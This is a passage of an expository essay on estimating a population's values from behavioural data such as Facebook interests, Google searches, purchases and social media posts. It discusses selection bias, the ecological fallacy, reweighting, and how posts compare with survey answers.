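The same system can still produce good figures. *Analyzing gender inequality through large-scale Facebook advertising data* (2017) compared the proportions of men and women who use Facebook in different countries. The results matched surveys about as well as the surveys matched each other. But users tell Facebook their gender, while most of their interests have to be inferred, so this result is better evidence that the system can count people than that it can infer their interests.

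Obradovich and colleagues committed to publishing their data and code in public repositories on OSF and GitHub, which would let other researchers check the calculations. But repeating the measurement would require Facebook to offer the same interests, assign them in the same way and allow the same access. Facebook already restricted much of the API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. If someone found different distances between countries today, they would have trouble telling whether the cultures or the advertising system had changed.

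### Searches

People may tell a search engine things they would hide from an interviewer. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) used search data to estimate how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice. Prejudice is an attitude rather than a value, but researchers could use the same method to study values.

For 196 American media markets (areas that receive the same television stations), he estimated the share of Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that included a notorious slur for black people. He left out later searches so that dislike of Obama as a candidate would not affect the figures. Google hides the numbers for rare searches, so he obtained figures for searches that included "weather", then for searches that included either "weather" or the slur, and subtracted the first from the second.

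He then looked at how much better or worse Obama did in each market in 2008 than John Kerry, the white Democrat who had run in 2004:

Obama's share − Kerry's share = β₀ + β₁ × search rate + other factors

The other factors included unemployment, region, education, age, ethnic make-up and searches for related words. After controlling for all of these, Obama lost 1.78 percentage points for each additional standard deviation in an area's search rate. The average market was 2.34 standard deviations above the lowest one. Assuming prejudice lost him no votes in the lowest market, it lost him 1.78 × 2.34, or about 4.2 points, nationally. The estimate for 2012 was 4.0 points. With other sets of controls, the 2008 estimate ranged from 3.1 to 5.0 points.

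Stephens-Davidowitz found little sign that these areas were turning against Democrats in general. In elections to the House of Representatives, the party's candidates did not lose significantly more ground in areas with high search rates. In polls about hypothetical contests, white voters in states with high rates were also less willing to support Obama than Hillary Clinton or John Edwards against the same Republicans.

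According to a rebuttal in The New Republic, Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia long before Obama ran, and many liberal candidates would have done badly in the same places. In the published study, Stephens-Davidowitz controlled for trends in the Democratic vote since 1996, and the loss per standard deviation fell only from 1.78 to 1.73 points. This weakens the objection, although the decline could still have sped up in 2008 for some other reason.

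The claim that searches reveal prejudice that surveys miss is harder to establish. When Stephens-Davidowitz replaced the search rate with answers to a national survey, his estimates of the vote share Obama lost to prejudice in 2008 fell to between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points. But The American Prospect pointed to other survey-based studies that estimated a loss of about 5 points. It also noted that the estimate depends on what the actual election is compared with. Stephens-Davidowitz compared it with an election in which every area was as tolerant as the most tolerant one. Other researchers have compared it with an election with no racial feeling for or against Obama, or one with a white candidate in his place.

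Some people who search for a slur only want to know what it means. Stephens-Davidowitz found that about a quarter of the searches also included the word "jokes", and he treated the spelling common in rap lyrics as a separate word. He also argued that stray searches matter little when there are many searches overall. The most common search containing "God" was for a video game, *God of War*, yet searches for "God" explained 65 per cent of the variation between states in how many people believe in God. Stray searches do no harm if they are about equally common everywhere, but if they are more common in some areas, the comparison goes wrong in the same way as the one between the two traditional countries.

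Most researchers who use Google's data do not check for this kind of problem. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, reviewed 360 studies. Only 35 per cent tested whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to, though about half of those measuring attitudes did. Google bases its figures on a random sample of searches, and for rare terms, two requests made on different days can show opposite trends. Only 7 per cent of the studies checked whether another sample would give similar results.

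### How Google Flu Trends drifted

A measure can also be accurate at first and become inaccurate later. Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu symptoms. Its estimates were meant to match figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which take about two weeks to appear.

Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball, for example, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The first version of their flu model still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which broke out at an unusual time of year.

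Google's engineers revised Flu Trends, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argue that changes to Google's own search engine were a likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting further searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "cough". People with ordinary colds may therefore have searched for flu more often than before. The model was still based on the old relationship between searches and illness, so these extra searches would have raised its flu estimates.

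By then, a simple projection from the CDC's old reports was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues stressed that such problems are not inherent to big data.

The CDC's reports made it possible to find and correct the drift. A measure of a country's values could drift for the same reasons, but each wave of the World Values Survey takes years. In the meantime, a change in a website's design could easily look like a change in the public's values.

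### Purchases

Purchases cost money, so they may be better evidence of what people care about than clicks or searches. In *Coming apart*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) used purchases to study whether groups of Americans are growing further apart culturally. They define the cultural distance between two groups as how well software can guess which group a person belongs to. If the groups are the same size, random guesses are right 50 per cent of the time, while guesses could be perfect if the groups had nothing in common.

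Bertrand and Kamenica took their data on purchases from annual surveys of between 15,000 and 22,000 people, who reported whether they had bought, used or owned thousands of products and brands. Other data covered television, films and magazines, social attitudes, how people spend their time, and what they name their babies. They compared rich and poor using the top and bottom quarters of household income among households of the same type. They trained the software on 70 per cent of the people in each sample and tested it on the rest.

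The software could tell rich from poor by their purchases and possessions 85 to 89 per cent of the time, with no clear trend since the early 1990s. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when it used films, television and magazines, again without much change. Most of the other gaps also stayed roughly constant. The main exceptions were that liberals and conservatives moved apart in their social attitudes, as did rich and poor to some extent, and that white and non-white Americans moved apart in what they bought. Men and women grew more alike in how they spent their time until 1995. The American Economic Association, which published the final version in 2023, also describes most of the gaps as roughly constant.

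A constant gap does not mean that anyone's values stayed the same, because both groups could have changed in the same direction. A wide gap also does not mean that the groups want different things. One of the survey's questions was whether people owned a dishwasher. Suppose that 60 per cent of both rich and poor households want one, but while all the rich households that want one can afford it, only a third of the poor ones can. Then 60 per cent of rich households and 20 per cent of poor ones own a dishwasher. Software that labelled every owner "rich" and everyone else "poor" would be right 70 per cent of the time, even though both groups are equally likely to want a dishwasher.

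Bertrand and Kamenica acknowledge this and distinguish purchases that depend on income from choices such as which film to watch. Because money matters less for much of what people watch and read, the 80 per cent figure suggests that rich and poor differ somewhat in taste. But even choices that cost nothing depend on other resources, such as spare time.

Prices cause similar problems. If butter doubles in price and people switch to margarine, their shopping changes even if their tastes do not. Availability matters too, since nobody can buy fresh fish in a town where no shop sells it. It also affects how we should read the Facebook distances. People in different regions of one country may have similar interests because they share shops, television channels and sports leagues. To learn about preferences from purchases, researchers need to compare people with similar incomes, prices and choices,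 or observe how the same people respond when one of these changes.

In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending* (2019), Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire tested whether purchases reveal what individuals are like. They combined two million spending records with survey answers from 2,193 account holders who used a British money-management app. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.15 for the five broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure, which include extraversion, so the predictions explained about 2 per cent of the variation.

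They had more success with narrower traits, including materialism, the importance people attach to possessions. Of the traits they studied, materialism is probably the closest to a value. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with 1,306 bank customers, predicting materialism and self-control relatively well and most broad personality traits less well. This makes sense for materialism, which is partly about buying things. Materialistic people in Gladstone's study spent more on jewellery, for instance. Spending may not reveal values such as benevolence or tradition as well, since people can often express those without buying anything.

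Predictions were also less accurate for people in very deprived areas. Matz, quoted by MTV Lebanon, suggested that such areas may offer fewer opportunities to spend money in ways that reflect a person's psychology. In a comparison between regions, people in poorer places could therefore appear to have weaker or different preferences when they only had less choice.

### What people eat and what they post

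Good independent records of what people actually did are uncommon. *Biased Bytes* (Gligorić, Đorđević and West, 2022) used something close to one for food in Switzerland. It compared 3,692 photographs of food on Twitter with 24,120 from an app whose users photograph everything they eat.

Across 155 types of food, the rank correlation between frequency on Twitter and frequency in the app was 0.49, so foods that were common in one tended to be common in the other. But people are more inclined to share a photograph of a birthday cake than one of buttered toast. Cake was 12 times more frequent on Twitter than in the app and burgers 10 times, while bread was 2.5 times more frequent in the app and butter 5.5 times.

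The researchers also asked 595 online workers to compare pairs of photographs of the same kind of food, one from Twitter and one from the app. The workers judged the Twitter dish tastier in 62 per cent of the comparisons. A typical dish on Twitter would have ranked among the tastiest 26 per cent of dishes of its kind in the app. So even after adjusting for the amount of cake, the Twitter photographs would make Swiss meals seem tastier than they are.

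The app's users were volunteers and may not eat like everyone else in Switzerland. Gligorić and colleagues point out that the comparison proves only that at least one of the sources is wrong, though they think Twitter is more likely to be the wrong one. The study also gives reason for caution about correlations of around 0.5, like the one between the Facebook and survey distances, because it found a correlation of that size alongside twelvefold errors about particular foods.

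### From groups to people

Even an accurate comparison between populations may not reveal anything about the people in them. To assume otherwise is to commit the ecological fallacy, in which someone takes a relationship between groups and treats it as a relationship between individuals. Consider three imaginary towns of 100 people each, where some of the residents search online for advice on leaving the church:

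| Town | Religious residents | Residents who search for how to leave the church | Religious residents who search for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 8 | 0 |

More people make the search in the more religious towns, and the correlation between religiousness and searching across the three towns is 1. But nobody who makes the search is religious, and across all 300 individuals the correlation is about −0.25. Searching is more common in the more religious towns because people who don't believe have more reason to look for a way out when most of their town goes to church.

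An analyst with only the town totals could use the searches to estimate, perhaps very accurately, how religious a fourth town is. But if she concluded that the people who make the search are religious, she would be wrong about every one of them.

The studies of Facebook and Google have the same limit. Stephens-Davidowitz showed that Obama did worse in areas with more searches for the slur, which is what he needed to estimate the votes lost nationwide. His data do not show that the people who searched for it were the ones who refused to vote for Obama. Similarly, if countries where many people like a certain kind of music are also more generous, we cannot assume that fans of the music are generous.

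Other differences between groups can produce a link. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* covered 14,579 interests and attributes the most extreme links between lifestyle and politics to demographics. Age, for example, may explain the link between Snapchat and low conservation scores in Kalimeri's study.

A measure that works well for individuals within one country may also fail when researchers use it to compare countries, as happened with the classifier whose sensitivity fell from 0.60 to 0.55. To compare countries, researchers therefore need to know that the traces mean the same thing in each one, as well as checking them against the same people's questionnaire answers. Even a correct national figure doesn't show what a particular person values. If 70 per cent of a country values tradition highly, a chatbot that assumes this of every user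 there will be wrong about 30 in every 100.

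## Whose behaviour gets recorded?

Even if researchers could read each person's values perfectly from their behavioural traces, a national estimate would cover only the people who left traces, and would give the most weight to those who left the most. A group's share of the data depends on how many of its members use a service, how many of those users do anything visible on it, and how often they do it.

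The effects of these filters multiply. In 2026, 65 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they used TikTok, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center. If half the users in each group posted videos, and the younger ones posted twice as often, a thousand young adults would produce about twelve times as many videos as a thousand older ones.

### Who uses a service

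ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet (ITU, 2026). The agency's breakdown appears in Wang's report for the Xinhua news agency, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (2026). In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with only 32 per cent in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82 per cent of people in towns and cities are online, compared with 63 per cent in the countryside. The share is 86 per cent among people aged 15 to 24 and 74 per cent among everyone else.

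These gaps affect comparisons between countries, such as the one Obradovich's team made with Facebook interests. The interests could describe nearly everyone in a rich country, but in a poor one they describe at most the third of people who are online, who probably live in cities more often than those who are offline. Some of the measured distance between the two countries may come from comparing nearly all of one population with a more urban minority of the other.

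Within a country, the choice of platform matters too. Pew's survey of 5,511 American adults asked which platforms they ever use (figures in per cent):

| | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 95 | 91 | 85 | 65 | 77 | 90 |
| TikTok | 65 | 45 | 31 | 11 | 44 | 29 |
| Snapchat | 56 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 26 | 22 |
| X | 31 | 20 | 17 | 7 | 14 | 24 |

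All four lean young, but poorer people use TikTok more than richer people do, and richer people use X more. A study of the public's values on both sites could therefore find a difference that comes entirely from who uses each one. Young people are also overrepresented in conversations with chatbots. In the UK, 54 per cent of adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 79 per cent of those aged 16 to 24, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026).

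The mix of users also changes over time. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of Americans who used no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and by 7 points among those under 30, according to two large election surveys analysed in Törnberg's *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025).

### Who acts, and how often

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 89 per cent of adult internet users are on social media, but only 49 per cent of those actively post, share or comment. That is about 44 in every 100 adults online. In 2024, 61 per cent of social media users were active in this way, but Ofcom has since changed its method, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Platforms still log what the inactive users watch, but a researcher who collects only public posts has no data from them.

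Even among people who post, some post far more than others. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter had made 98 per cent of the public ones. Twitter was similar in 2021, when the most active quarter of American users wrote about 97 per cent of the tweets, according to another Pew study reported by Social Media Today. Pew found that these users posted a median of 65 tweets a month, while the median for everyone else was zero.

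Participation is uneven even in South Korea, where access is nearly equal. Nearly nine in ten Koreans who read news online use Naver News. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left there over 13 years. On average, the busiest tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. The imbalance was greatest under political news, and it grew during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more likely to be hostile.

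Suppose the busiest tenth of commenters write half the comments. If 70 per cent of these commenters and 40 per cent of the others support a policy, overall support among commenters is 43 per cent. An analyst who counts comments instead of people would put support at 55 per cent, making a minority position look like a majority one.

The imbalance seems to extend beyond any one site. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) studied X, YouTube and Gab, a network with much looser moderation. On each platform, inequality in how much accounts posted and how many reactions they attracted stayed broadly stable over time.

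Which people are most active can change quickly, however. Törnberg estimates that in 2020 Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in political posting on Twitter. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. Yet the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic, and the margin in the national presidential vote had moved by only about six points. An analyst who treated posts as a measure of public opinion would have reported a large shift in opinion, when most of the change came from Democrats posting less while still visiting the site.

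Researchers can partly correct for this by averaging each person's posts first, so that everyone who posts counts once. But this gives no weight to people who never post.

### How a small bias outweighs a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

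Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of what the researcher is measuring, which is larger when people differ more. The key term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the thing measured. If traditional people leave traces slightly more often than others, ρ is positive and the data make the country look more traditional than it is.

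The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of why people are in the data. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between being in the data and the thing measured, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation between two variables times their standard deviations. Being in the data is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a share *f* of people, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* gives √((1 − *f*) / *f*).

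Suppose a country has 50 million adults, half of whom value tradition highly. A platform has data on 25 million of them, and ρ is 0.05. The platform then has data on 52.5 per cent of the people who value tradition and 47.5 per cent of those who don't, a difference few analysts would notice. The middle term is 1 because *f* is one half, and σ is 0.5 for a share of one half. The error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the share in the platform's data is 52.5 per cent.

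A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5 / √400, which is also 0.025, so the 25 million records are about as informative as 400 people chosen at random. Yet the usual formula for a margin of error would give the analyst 52.5 per cent, plus or minus 0.02 points, a range far from the true value. Meng warns that more data makes analysts more confident in such wrong answers.

For other cases, the equivalent random sample is roughly:

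*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / ρ²

With the same correlation of 0.05, data on 90 per cent of the population would be as informative as a random sample of 3,600 people, and data on 10 per cent would be as informative as a random sample of 44. Size protects against bias when the data include almost everyone. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog, warns against assuming the same of large datasets without that coverage.

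Much smaller correlations can also make a sample far less informative when *f* is small. Meng estimated from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in the 2016 election, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

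Random sampling works because a lottery has no connection with anyone's opinions. Among the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, random sampling would have kept ρ at around 0.00008. Nothing similar keeps ρ low when people select themselves, and a researcher can't calculate ρ from the data alone, because the data cover only the people who were included. The calculation also requires an outside figure for the whole population. ρ differs from question to question, so a platform's data may accurately measure how much a country values benevolence but not how much it values tradition. The formula also assumes that each record is correct, so a classifier's mistakes would be an additional source of error.

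### The vaccine surveys

The formula is always true, so the remaining question is whether correlations large enough to matter occur in carefully run studies. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this in 2021, because the CDC was publishing counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared these counts with three surveys.

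Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group collected about 250,000 answers a week from Facebook users. By May their survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 answers per round, overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 respondents per round, but its error was about 4 points, and the CDC's figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

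The Facebook survey collected about 250,000 answers a week from a population of about 255 million adults, so *f* in Meng's formula was roughly 0.001 and the middle term was about 32. With σ at about 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to produce the 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's weekly answers carried less information than 10 answers from a random sample.

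The small poll did well because of how Ipsos recruited people. It invited them by post from a list of home addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who lacked them. Small size is no advantage in itself, and two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys the team examined also missed the CDC's figure.

*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply from the team that ran the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated uptake. But it says the survey was designed to detect trends and compare places, which a survey can do if its bias stays about the same. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well. The reply also points out that ρ is calculated from the total error, so it includes the effect of wrong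 answers as well as selection.

Their defence works well for rankings but less well for trends. The survey showed uptake rising in each state, but its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. A biased record of values might likewise show which regions are more traditional, as long as the bias is similar everywhere. But an analyst could not assume that the bias stays constant over time on X, where the balance of posters swung by 50 points in four years.

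### Reweighting

The standard remedy is reweighting. Researchers count people from under-represented groups more heavily, until the groups' shares in the data match their shares in the population. Consider a town of 2,000 adults:

| | Adults | Adults who value tradition | Posters | Posters who value tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 120 |
| 40 and over | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 50 |

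Half the town values tradition, but only 170 of the 500 posters do (34 per cent), of whom 120 are younger and 50 are older. Younger people are half the adults but four-fifths of the posters, so each younger poster gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each older poster gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted number who value tradition is 120 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5 = 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent.

Reweighting has therefore removed 6 points of the 16-point error. It would have removed all of it if posters were like other people of their age. In that case 160 of the young posters and 60 of the older ones would value tradition, and the weighted share would be exactly 50 per cent. But only 30 per cent of the young posters value tradition, compared with about 47 per cent of the young people who stay silent. Giving older posters more weight corrects the age mix, but they still think differently from the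 silent older people they represent. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on a few people. By the usual approximation, these 500 weighted posters give an average about as precise as 320 unweighted ones.

Active and silent members of the same group differ in practice. Törnberg found that people who felt warmly towards their own party and coldly towards the other one posted about politics most often. If a researcher reweights posters to match the country's mix of Democrats and Republicans, the sample will still overrepresent strong partisans within each party.

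The vaccine surveys had the same problem. In late March, only 14 per cent of Household Pulse respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 per cent of adults. The Census Bureau weighted by education, as well as by race, age and sex, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Better recruitment accounted for far more of the Axios–Ipsos poll's advantage over the Facebook survey than better weights did. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one round of the poll by age and gender alone, the main variables the Facebook survey used, its estimate became slightly worse but was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey.

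Researchers could weight the data by more characteristics, including values themselves. But to weight by values, they would need to know how common those values are in the population, which is what they were trying to find out. They would also need to know each poster's characteristics, which platforms can often only guess.

### People who leave no record

Weighting can't correct for people who have no counterpart in the data. Suppose a perfect measure shows that 40 per cent of internet users value tradition highly in a low-income country where 32 per cent of people are online. The national share could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if nobody offline does, to 81 per cent, if everybody offline does. With 93 per cent online, the range would be 37 to 44 per cent. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the data can't show where in the range it falls.

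Excluding even a few offline people can change a poll's result. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 respondents without internet access from one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll, its estimate of vaccine uptake rose by half a percentage point.

Children are missing for other reasons. Many platforms officially exclude younger ones, and a child who watches cartoons on a parent's account may show up in the data as an adult who likes cartoons. More may soon disappear from the records, since nearly six in ten American adults want to ban under-16s from social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*. Checking the data against the World Values Survey wouldn't reveal the gap, because that survey samples adults. The people who choose the data are deciding, without discussing it, whether a population's values should include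 those of its children.

People who avoid tracking are a harder case, because their reason for avoiding it may be one of the values under study. Suppose 30 of every 100 adults care a great deal about privacy. Half of them block tracking, as do a tenth of the other 70. The data then include 15 of the people who care a great deal and 63 of the others, so the measured share is 19 per cent instead of 30. Reweighting by age or income won't fix this if blocking is equally common at every age and income.

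Avoidance can also be partial. Ofcom found that 49 per cent of adults worry that their posts could cause them problems in future, up from 43 per cent a year earlier, and some of the people it interviewed have stopped posting. Sen and colleagues point out that users who hold back everything relevant look the same as people who never joined. They add that people may change what they do or withdraw if they learn that researchers are studying their traces. Even the modest accuracy of Kalimeri's study of browsing and phone use was achieved only with people who had agreed to have their activity logged.

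## When social media posts and survey answers disagree, which is right?

Kalimeri's team, like most researchers who test behavioural traces, treated people's questionnaire answers as correct and counted every mismatch as the software's mistake. But the questionnaire answers could be wrong instead. Someone might tick a box without much thought but post sincerely. Others might perform for an audience online and be franker in an anonymous survey. To tell which source is more accurate, researchers need posts and survey answers from the same people.

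### One tweet against one survey

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared attitudes toward Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines in social media posts and survey answers. Such attitudes should be easier to infer from a post than values, since a tweet about masks explicitly mentions its subject.

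The survey ran online in the United States from April 2020. Each round had about 20,000 respondents, and 14 per cent gave their Twitter handles when invited to. The team used the survey answers to group people as for, against or neutral on each subject. They then sampled similar numbers of people from each group, and one tweet from each person on a given subject, giving 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves to protect the respondents' privacy. For each tweet, two of them made a judgement and recorded how confident they were, and a third settled any disagreement.

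| Subject | Respondents neutral in the survey | Tweets where at least one reader was very confident | Labels compared with survey answers, leaving out neutral respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 8% | 52% | "For" matched over 90% of the time; about 25% of "against" labels were wrong by the survey |
| Masks | 18% | 72% | "Against" matched over 90% of the time; about 30% of "for" labels were wrong by the survey |
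| Vaccines | 44% | 60% | "Against" matched over 90% of the time; about 30% of "for" labels were wrong by the survey |
| Lockdowns | 37% | 39% | "Against" matched over 90% of the time |

The readers almost never recognised a neutral person. They mostly used the neutral label when a tweet gave no sign of its writer's opinion. On vaccines, the method therefore could not identify the 44 per cent of respondents who had not firmly decided.

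The 30 per cent error for masks partly reflects how the team chose its sample. Suppose readers see tweets from 100 supporters and 100 opponents of masks, and label every supporter correctly but mistake 43 opponents for supporters. Then 43 of the 143 apparent supporters, or 30 per cent, are opponents. Among the survey respondents, however, 66 per cent supported masks and only 15 per cent opposed them. If readers mistook opponents for supporters at the same rate in that group, about 9 per cent of apparent supporters would be opponents. By the same reasoning, the "against" labels would be correct less than 90 per cent of the time with so few opponents.

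The national estimate would still be wrong. Among people with a definite view, 11 per cent would appear to oppose masks, compared with 19 per cent in the survey. The readers' mistakes don't cancel out because they mostly go in one direction. On all four subjects, the tweets made people look more liberal than their survey answers did.

Tweets can still be useful for comparing places. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) used software to estimate the share of each state's Twitter users who favoured masks in the first half of July 2020. Those shares correlated at 0.63 with the results of a New York Times survey from the same two weeks. As with the Facebook vaccine survey, the ranking of the states may be sound even if each state's figure is too high.

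### Why they disagreed

Some people had changed their minds. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, while most of the tweets about masks came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. Many of the vaccine tweets came from people announcing that they had just been vaccinated, including some who had told the survey months earlier that they were extremely unlikely to get a vaccine. Their survey answers and their tweets could both have been accurate at the time.

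Joseph and colleagues tested whether the time between a tweet and a survey answer could explain all of the disagreement between them. If it did, a person's tweet and survey answer should agree about as often as the same person's answers to two surveys equally far apart. The two surveys agreed substantially more often, however long the gap. This is good evidence that timing wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that the surveys were more accurate, because people who misread a question once may well misread it again.

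A tweet and a survey answer can also disagree because they are about different things. A parent who has spent the spring teaching two children at home might retweet a message that staying home with children is more stressful than going to work, yet strongly approve in the survey of asking people to stay home. A reader who sees only the retweet could easily label her an opponent of lockdowns, but she supports the policy and is complaining about the strain it causes. About 6 per cent of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents, many of whom backed the restrictions.

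Lockdowns affected so much of life that the readers often couldn't agree about what a tweet meant. For the 61 per cent of lockdown tweets where neither reader was very confident, their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Values are at least as broad as lockdowns, so readers would probably have the same trouble inferring them from tweets. An analyst might infer from the parent's retweet that she values work above family.

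The remaining disagreements come from mistakes on both sides. Readers misjudge tweets, respondents misunderstand questions, and some people may have given a handle that wasn't theirs. The researchers' scoring rules can also cause disagreements. They added up answers to four questions about lockdown measures, each scored from 1 to 4, and counted any total from 7 to 13 as neutral. Someone who strongly approved of closing restaurants and cancelling large events, but strongly disapproved of closing businesses and asking people to stay home, would score 10. That person would count as neutral despite having four strong opinions, and a reader could reasonably label them differently.

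### The case against surveys

Survey respondents sometimes give the answer that makes them look good. More than 40 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they went to church every week, but attendance records showed that fewer than 22 per cent did, according to research by Hadaway and Marlar that Yu describes in *Reliability of self-report data*. The polls were badly wrong about attendance but may be more accurate about values, since people who exaggerate how often they go to church presumably think that going is good, or at least that others think so.

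Researchers can estimate this kind of bias with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 per cent of people hold the sensitive view, and no individual has had to admit to it. Comparing this figure with the answers to a direct question shows how much people hide. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 30 years of these experiments and found that the bias was often under 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. A general suspicion that people lie to pollsters is therefore a poor reason to trust their posts over their survey answers, though a 10-point bias could reverse many close results.

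The wording of a question also matters. *Social Desirability Strategies*, a chapter from a course on surveys, repeats the standard advice for questions about sensitive behaviour, which includes making them longer, using familiar words and even deliberately using loaded wording to encourage honesty. If such changes help, some of the answers to the original question depended on its phrasing.

Respondents may also have no answer ready. If an interviewer asks how long you used your phone yesterday, you probably have to estimate. Questions about opinions can work the same way. Someone answering a survey in mid-2020 about a vaccine that didn't exist yet may have formed a view in the few seconds before choosing an option. And in an online survey, software can now fill in the answers instead of a person.

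### The case against posts

People who post on social media also want to look good, and they know who might be reading. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) asked 390 American social media users whether their posts differed from their private beliefs. On average, participants agreed that the two differed and that they felt pressure to conform. One wanted to call for a ceasefire in Palestine but posted milder opinions for fear of being called antisemitic. However, 29 per cent said they exaggerated their opinions online. Because some people soften their views and others exaggerate them, an analyst can't correct for this by adjusting every post in the same direction.

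Other people say nothing. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is and silences more of those who hold it. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tested this in political communities on Reddit. They asked members how likely they would be to share their opinion on subjects such as abortion and military spending if nobody had yet expressed it in the discussion. Members were likely to share it 47.2 per cent of the time when they thought most of the community agreed with them, compared with 27.9 per cent when they did not.

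A difference of that size could greatly change a community's apparent politics. In r/politics, a large American political news forum, 58.6 per cent of active members described themselves as liberal, but 74.4 per cent of the links that members posted went to liberal-leaning sources. Suppose all the liberals there believe they are in the majority and everyone else believes they are in the minority. If both groups spoke up at the rates in the survey, liberals would write about 71 per cent of the comments, which is most of the way from 58.6 to 74.4. This is only a rough check, because the rates come from 58 people describing what they would do in an imaginary situation, and sharing a link is different from stating an opinion.

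Wang's participants were least willing to express their true opinions on the subjects they considered most divisive, such as politics and social justice. But within each subject, people who thought it more divisive were slightly more willing to post about it. Public posts may therefore be an especially poor guide to opinion on the issues where a society most needs to know what its members think.

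### A loud minority and a false norm

People who post can give everyone else a wrong idea of what is normal. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. Across three studies with 1,090 people, the average guess was about 41 per cent. The true share was 3.1 per cent, but those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, including much that was not toxic. In one of the studies, participants estimated the toxic accounts' share of all content quite accurately, at 38 per cent. They seem to have noticed how much these accounts posted without realising how few of them there were.

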